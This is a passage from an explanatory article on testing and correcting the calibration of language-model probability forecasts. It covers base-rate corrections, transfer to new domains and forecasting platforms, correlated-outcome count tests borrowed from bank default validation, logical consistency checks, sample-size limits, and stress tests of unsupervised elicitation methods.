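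Igoe and colleagues then told the models to start from a probability of 50%. This improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse. Unlike a logit shift, an instruction can change how a model weighs the evidence.

Correcting the forecasts arithmetically would probably have made better use of the same base rate. If Claude's forecasts were too low at every level of confidence, the average gap between its forecasts and the base rate in each domain equals its calibration error there. Adding that gap to each forecast would have improved its Brier score by about 0.070, compared with 0.078 from Platt scaling. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 0.072 and 0.082. The estimates for adding the gap, calculated from the published results, are upper limits, because errors in opposite directions would make the average gap smaller. But they suggest that one number per domain could have produced most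 of the improvement that Platt scaling got from roughly 1,000 answers per domain.

Unlike these corrections, training also improved the ranking. The Ibis0 classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it, reached an AUC of 0.820. After Platt scaling, its Brier score was 0.171, still much better than Claude's 0.200. The improvement took 32,000 answers per domain. Some hidden results from the test appeared as evidence in training, including 53% of those for genetic associations. Removing these cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

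A model that scores well can still respond badly to new evidence. The researchers compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the observed odds that the hypothesis was supported. The classifier's changes, measured in log-odds, were about 2.4 times too large. The Ibis0 version that states a probability without written reasoning made changes of nearly the right size. The size of these changes matters for open research questions, where evidence keeps arriving and nobody can check the forecasts along the way.

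### A domain without answers

To imitate a field with no answers, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. Each cell below gives the results before training, after training on the other two domains, and after training on all three, in that order.

| Domain left out | Brier score | Squared calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 / 0.254 / 0.206 | 0.128 / 0.021 / 0.004 | 0.015 / 0.018 / 0.047 |
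| Gene dependency | 0.286 / 0.234 / 0.171 | 0.085 / 0.035 / 0.008 | 0.049 / 0.049 / 0.086 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 / 0.299 / 0.154 | 0.116 / 0.055 / 0.011 | 0.012 / 0.005 / 0.105 |

Training on the other domains produced 58% to 86% of the calibration improvement that came from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. The researchers conclude that the model kept the right scale of probabilities but lacked the knowledge to rank hypotheses in an unfamiliar domain.

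The transferred model was still poorly calibrated. The typical gap between forecast and observed frequency, found by taking square roots, was 15 percentage points for drug effects, 19 for gene dependency and 23 for genetic associations. The model beat a constant forecast of 50% only for gene dependency.

The calibration may also have transferred largely because the benchmark is balanced, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the hypotheses in each domain are supported, so a base rate learned in two domains also holds in the third. A model that learned only this rate and assigned 50% to every hypothesis would be perfectly calibrated in the new domain. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a general skill at judging uncertainty from knowledge of one base rate.

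Base rates differ between fields. Suppose a model is trained on a set of hypotheses of which half are true, then applied to a field where 10% are true. If this is a pure label shift, prior correction divides the model's odds by nine, so a forecast of 80% becomes about 31% and one of 50% becomes 10%.

Even this correction may be inexact, because the researchers also changed the mix of unsupported hypotheses. In about a third of the unsupported drug hypotheses, the drug had a significant effect in the opposite direction. Such reversals would be much rarer among the original measurements, most of which showed no significant effect.

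### Transfer to another prediction platform

Forecasting experiments show that a correction fitted on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another. Dai and colleagues fitted several corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. They also tested the model from *Future-as-Label*, which was trained on news events. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-32B.

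| Correction | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| *Future-as-Label* training | 0.046 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

On Kalshi, three of the four corrections made the model's calibration worse. Someone without the Kalshi answers would have had good reason to expect them to improve it.

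A change in the base rate is a likely cause. After Platt scaling, the model predicted 83% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions correctly, the same score it would get by always answering "no", since 17% of those events happened. On Kalshi it predicted only 60% correctly. If it was still answering "no" almost every time, about 40% of the Kalshi events happened, and a curve fitted to questions about rarer events made the forecasts too low. Kalshi's base rate would have revealed this error without any individual answers.

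The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator may have done better because it takes the question as input along with the forecast, so it can correct forecasts differently for different kinds of questions. Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct every 70% forecast the same way.

Other transfers have gone well. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news forecasts also improved calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence in mathematics and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though it reports that calibration on unfamiliar questions remains difficult. *CHAIN* (2026), a method for forecasting events, had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on four datasets unlike those used to develop it. These results show that improvements in calibration can carry over to different kinds of questions, but each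 test used questions with known answers.

It also matters whether the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to judge which of two responses is better and accepts only its more confident verdicts. It sets the confidence threshold on answered examples so that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. When the threshold was set on an easy benchmark and applied to a harder one, up to 20% were wrong. When it was set on a hard benchmark and applied to an easier one, only 3.5% to 6.7% were wrong, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. If open research questions are harder than the ones already answered, calibrating a model on the answered ones will tend to make it overconfident about the open ones.

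### Resolvable and unresolvable questions

The questions available for training differ systematically from the ones people most want answered. One difference is that their deadlines are short. The horizons in *Future-as-Label* run from days to several weeks, and those in the scoring-rule and web-search experiments stop at 90 days. A model can learn from such questions how quickly polls or trade negotiations change within a month, but it learns little about how often a 30-year forecast fails because of an invention or a war that nobody considered.

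Resolvable questions are also unusually clear. Chandak and colleagues generated 744,963 questions from news articles and kept 52,183, or 7%. The first check alone rejected 60%, most often because the article didn't settle the question unambiguously. Some of the other cuts were unrelated to clarity, such as keeping only one question per article and dropping numerical answers. Turtel and colleagues also discarded events whose outcomes their system could not establish with high confidence.

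Ambiguity causes errors that a model can't learn to correct from clear questions. Suppose a model assigns an 80% chance to a theory being broadly right. If the theory is right, experts who agree on the evidence would still call it "confirmed" only three quarters of the time. If they never confirm a wrong theory, the right forecast for a verdict of "confirmed" is 80% × 75% = 60%. A dataset that excludes disputed verdicts contains no examples of this drop.

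News-based training has a further problem with scientific questions. Chandak and colleagues note that newspapers report some events late, including scientific breakthroughs. A question that appears to be about the future may therefore be about a result that researchers had already announced. Such questions are easier than real forecasts, so a model trained on them could become overconfident about discoveries that nobody has made yet.

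## Testing calibration with few answers or none

A correction that worked on other questions can make new forecasts worse, so an analyst needs to test it on the new ones. The possible tests depend on whether the analyst has a total, totals for several groups, a few individual answers, or only the forecasts.

### Counting the true claims

The simplest test compares the number of true claims a forecaster predicts with the actual number. Suppose an AI system gives each of 200 claims a probability of 70%. If it is calibrated, about 140 should be true. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

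√(200 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 6.5.

A total of 120 would then look like strong evidence of miscalibration. It is three standard deviations below the expected total, and a calibrated system would get a total that low less than once in 500 tries.

But claims that rest on the same method or theory tend to be true or false together. If every pair of n outcomes has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. With ρ = 0.05 and 200 claims, the variance is almost 11 times as large, and the standard deviation rises to 21. A total of 120 is then ordinary, because a calibrated system would do that badly about one time in five or six. A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice between any two claims, but its effect adds up over the 19,900 pairs that 200 claims form.

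Collecting more claims of the same kind hardly helps. With this correlation, 200 claims give as much information about calibration as 18 independent ones would, and 2,000 claims give as much as 20.

Bank regulators face this problem when they check banks' estimates of how many borrowers will default. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, warned that the standard test is unreliable because defaults are correlated. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* gives the example of 1,000 loans with a forecast default rate of 1%, of which 19 default. The chance of at least 19 defaults is 0.7% if the loans are independent, but 11.1% if the borrowers' underlying finances have a correlation of 5%. (The correlation between the defaults themselves is then only about 0.4%.)

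The assumption of independence also makes a large difference in real data. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, tested European banks' default forecasts for loans to small and medium-sized companies. Assuming independence, they found that the forecasts were too low for 16.7% of the lending. After they allowed for correlation between borrowers and between years, the figure was about 3%.

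An analyst can't measure the correlation from a single total. With totals for several separate periods or fields, an analyst can use the variation in the results instead of an assumed standard deviation. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* describes such a test for yearly default rates. The test doesn't require borrowers to be independent within a year. In simulations with five years of data and a forecast of 2%, it rejected a correct forecast about 2% of the time. It almost always rejected the forecast when the true rate was 5%, but did so only 20% of the time when the true rate was 2.5%.

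For forecasts of world events, the outcomes in different test periods must not share a major cause. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the result of one presidential election affects the answers to many political and economic questions. They recommend several test periods with different starting dates, so that the result of any one election is unknown in only one of them. Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects also helps. If the 200 claims came from ten unrelated fields and were correlated, at 0.05, only within each field, the standard deviation would be 9 instead of 21, and a total of 120 would again be suspicious.

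A single count of true claims across all confidence levels tests only mean calibration. Testing each level separately requires a count for each one, and with many levels, at least one is likely to fail by chance. If a calibrated forecaster uses 20 levels and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test avoids this by squaring the difference between the expected and observed counts at each level, dividing it by the expected variance, and testing the sum over all levels once. It also assumes independence.

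### Predicting held-out totals

When totals are available for many groups, an analyst can fit a correction on some groups and use it to predict the totals of the others. In the earlier example with two groups, the totals implied that 72% of the high-confidence claims and 22% of the low-confidence ones were true. Those totals couldn't test the result, because two unknown rates can nearly always fit two totals, but a third group's total can test it. If half of the third group's claims have the high forecast, about 47% of all its claims should be true. With 100 independent claims, the standard deviation of that share is about four percentage points, so an actual share of 60% would be strong evidence that the rates differ between groups.

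This check can catch a wrong base rate, a curve fitted to noise, or a change from one year to the next. It can miss errors that cancel within each group, as in the ecological fallacy. If fields with more high forecasts also have more true claims, the third group's total could match the predicted 47% even if the system cannot tell true claims from false ones within any field.

Errors can also cancel between groups if the analyst adds the held-out totals together. Across all the banks that Casellina and colleagues studied, predicted default rates averaged about 1.5 times the actual rates, which looks cautious. For individual banks, predictions typically ranged from about half the actual rate to seven times it. Regulators worry about the banks at the low end, because one bank's excess caution doesn't protect another bank's depositors.

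The held-out groups should differ from the fitted ones in the same way that the questions to be corrected will. If the correction will be used in a new field, the analyst should hold out whole fields. The correction should also do better than predicting the same share of true claims for every group. If the groups were formed at random, their totals can also provide a noisy estimate of the Brier score, as described earlier.

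### Logical consistency

Some tests need no answers at all, because forecasts for related claims have to fit together:

- The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%.
- The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of either one. It also can't be less than the sum of their probabilities minus 100%.
- The probability that both are true must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

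For example, a model might give a drug a 60% chance of working in mice and, if it does, a 30% chance of working in people. It should then give the drug an 18% chance of working in both.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts, then compared these measurements with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A positive figure means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

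| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both claims true | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one claim true | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional probabilities were the best guide to accuracy, while checks on negation were useful on one set of questions and misleading on the other. The researchers tested few forecasters and left out those with Brier scores worse than 0.25. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, since better models tend to do better on both. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets, not far below the figures for the ten rules combined.

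Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. The rank correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so one model can be far more consistent than another but only slightly more accurate.

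Andrews and Sarkar also applied the test to returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The model they studied most closely, GPT-OSS-120B, was three to four times as inconsistent on these as on next-day returns.

Recent models pass most of the simple tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well at keeping mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of implications consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) therefore used a harder test, in which a model has to infer something the question doesn't state. Suppose a news source is either careful or careless, and a model thinks it is 70% likely to be careful. The model gives the source's latest report an 80% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if careless. The report's overall chance of being true should then be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

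GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by less than two percentage points on average, though other current models did much worse. Potash's questions had exact correct probabilities, so the errors could be measured directly. Within each of the seven models, larger inconsistencies came with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable: if the model in the example gives 60% when asked directly, its two estimates are 11 points apart, so their errors must add up to at least 11 points.

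That figure is only a minimum, because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Chen and Li (*Probability Contracts*, 2026) measured how much error this hides, again using problems with exact probabilities. They asked models about the same event in two equivalent ways. The disagreement between the answers revealed only 11% to 52% of the average error, depending on the model. The models also ranked differently on consistency than on accuracy. Kev, a small open model, was more accurate overall than the commercial service Jev, but the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 51 percentage points, compared with 9 for Jev.

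A perfectly consistent forecaster can be completely wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues note that someone who always says 50% passes several of their tests, and Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Consistency tests can miss such errors because they use only the forecasts. The three forecasters described earlier all made the same forecasts, 90% for half of the claims and 10% for the rest, so they would get the same result whether 90% or 10% of the confident claims were true.

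Calibration doesn't ensure consistency either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that common ways of reducing calibration error left logical violations unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

Making forecasts consistent can improve their combined accuracy while making some of them worse. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second probability can't be higher than the first, and the smallest correction changes both to 45%. If the right probabilities are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast worse but still improves the combined Brier score, for the same geometric reason that a calibrated reference model guarantees an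 improvement. The guarantee applies only to the whole set of related questions, so the forecast for the question that matters may get worse.

In the paper's experiments, which scored only the original questions, this kind of correction removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by just 2.8%. Asking an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts also made them fully consistent, but worsened the score by 4.0%. The best method improved it by 9.3%. Its model was trained on resolved questions and could read the reasoning behind each forecast, so most of the gain probably came from information that the probabilities alone don't contain.

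### A small sample of answers

Even a few individual answers can reveal errors that consistency tests and totals miss. If an analyst checks n claims at one confidence level and finds that a share p of them is true, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 answers it is at most five percentage points, so the observed share will be within about 10 points of the true share 95% of the time. Getting within five points takes nearly 400 answers, and checking ten confidence levels to within 10 points each takes about 1,000.

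Very high confidence is harder to verify. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports a check of 50 sets of related questions that found no mistakes. The true error rate could still have been as high as 5.8%, because a sample of 50 would then contain no errors 5% of the time. If an AI system gives answers with 99% confidence and the first 50 are all right, its true accuracy could easily be 95%.

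One test can combine all the confidence levels. A calibrated forecaster should have an average Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p), which anyone can compute from the forecasts. The Spiegelhalter test compares this with the actual score. For a forecaster who says only 90% or 10%, the expected score is 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.024 over 100 independent answers. If the forecaster leans the right way only 80% of the time, the score will be about 0.17, more than three standard deviations too high. The test can still miss errors, because each question changes the difference between the two scores by

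(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

This is zero for forecasts of 50%, and overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others.

How the analyst chooses the sample matters as much as its size. The analyst should draw questions at random from those that need correcting, rather than pick the ones that are easiest to check or that resolve first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one forecasting dataset were trivial, because anyone who knew they had already resolved could infer the answer.

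Random selection also removes the problem of correlated outcomes if the analyst is interested only in this set of claims, because the share that is true is already fixed and chance affects only which claims the analyst draws. Correlation matters again if the analyst will apply the correction to next year's claims.

A simple random sample may contain few claims at the confidence levels that matter most. If only 50 of 1,000 claims have forecasts above 90%, a sample of 100 will include about five of them. A better method is to draw a fixed number of claims at random from each level, then weight the results by how common each level is. Forecasters should not know which claims will be checked.

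Small samples can also make a good forecaster look miscalibrated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives five of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a 10% chance each of becoming pope. Only one cardinal can become pope, so the share of these forecasts that come true must be either 0% or 20%, both far from the forecast 10%, however good the forecasts are.

It can take more answers to show that a correction helped than to show that the original forecasts were wrong. Suppose forecasts of 90% and 10% should be 80% and 20%. Correcting them improves the Brier score by 0.01 on average, but with 100 answers the standard error of that improvement is 0.008. It takes about 250 answers, none of them used to fit the correction, for the improvement to be twice its standard error. Choosing between two models can take fewer answers if one is much better calibrated, as in the tests of base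 models described earlier.

### Stress tests of unsupervised elicitation

Researchers have also tried to get true answers out of language models without using any known answers, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether these methods still work under conditions likely in practice.

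One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. One method tested, contrast-consistent search, is a kind of consistency test. It records the model's internal activations after a statement that a solution is true and after a statement that it is false, then looks for a direction along which the two sets of activations get confident, opposite scores. Another method looks for the direction in which the two sets differ most.

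Compared with training on a balanced set, both methods did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all were wrong. The researchers had expected problems in both cases, because the methods first subtract the average activation for each kind of statement. Subtracting it should remove much of the information about truth when the solutions are all right or all wrong. Someone without answers wouldn't know how unbalanced the training set was, though they could get some warning from a base rate.

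A second experiment used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score correct solutions very high, wrong ones very low, and opinions in the middle. The researchers measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores, weighting both kinds of question equally. This share would be near 100% if the opinions all got similar middling scores, and it is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

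Every unsupervised method scored below 60%, as did the methods trained on easy questions with known answers. If the average score were the same for opinions and mathematics, a figure below 60% would mean that the spread of scores for opinions was more than 80% of the spread for mathematics. Yet some of these methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, so testing them only on mathematics would have made them look reliable.

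The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains that the methods failed in different ways. Some had learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of truth from falsehood. Another, which repeatedly used the model's own answers as examples for the next round, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture of school mathematics and political opinion is artificial, and the experiment measured relative scores, not calibrated probabilities. But calibration tests can't detect this kind of overconfidence, because a question with no correct answer has no outcome to compare with the forecast.
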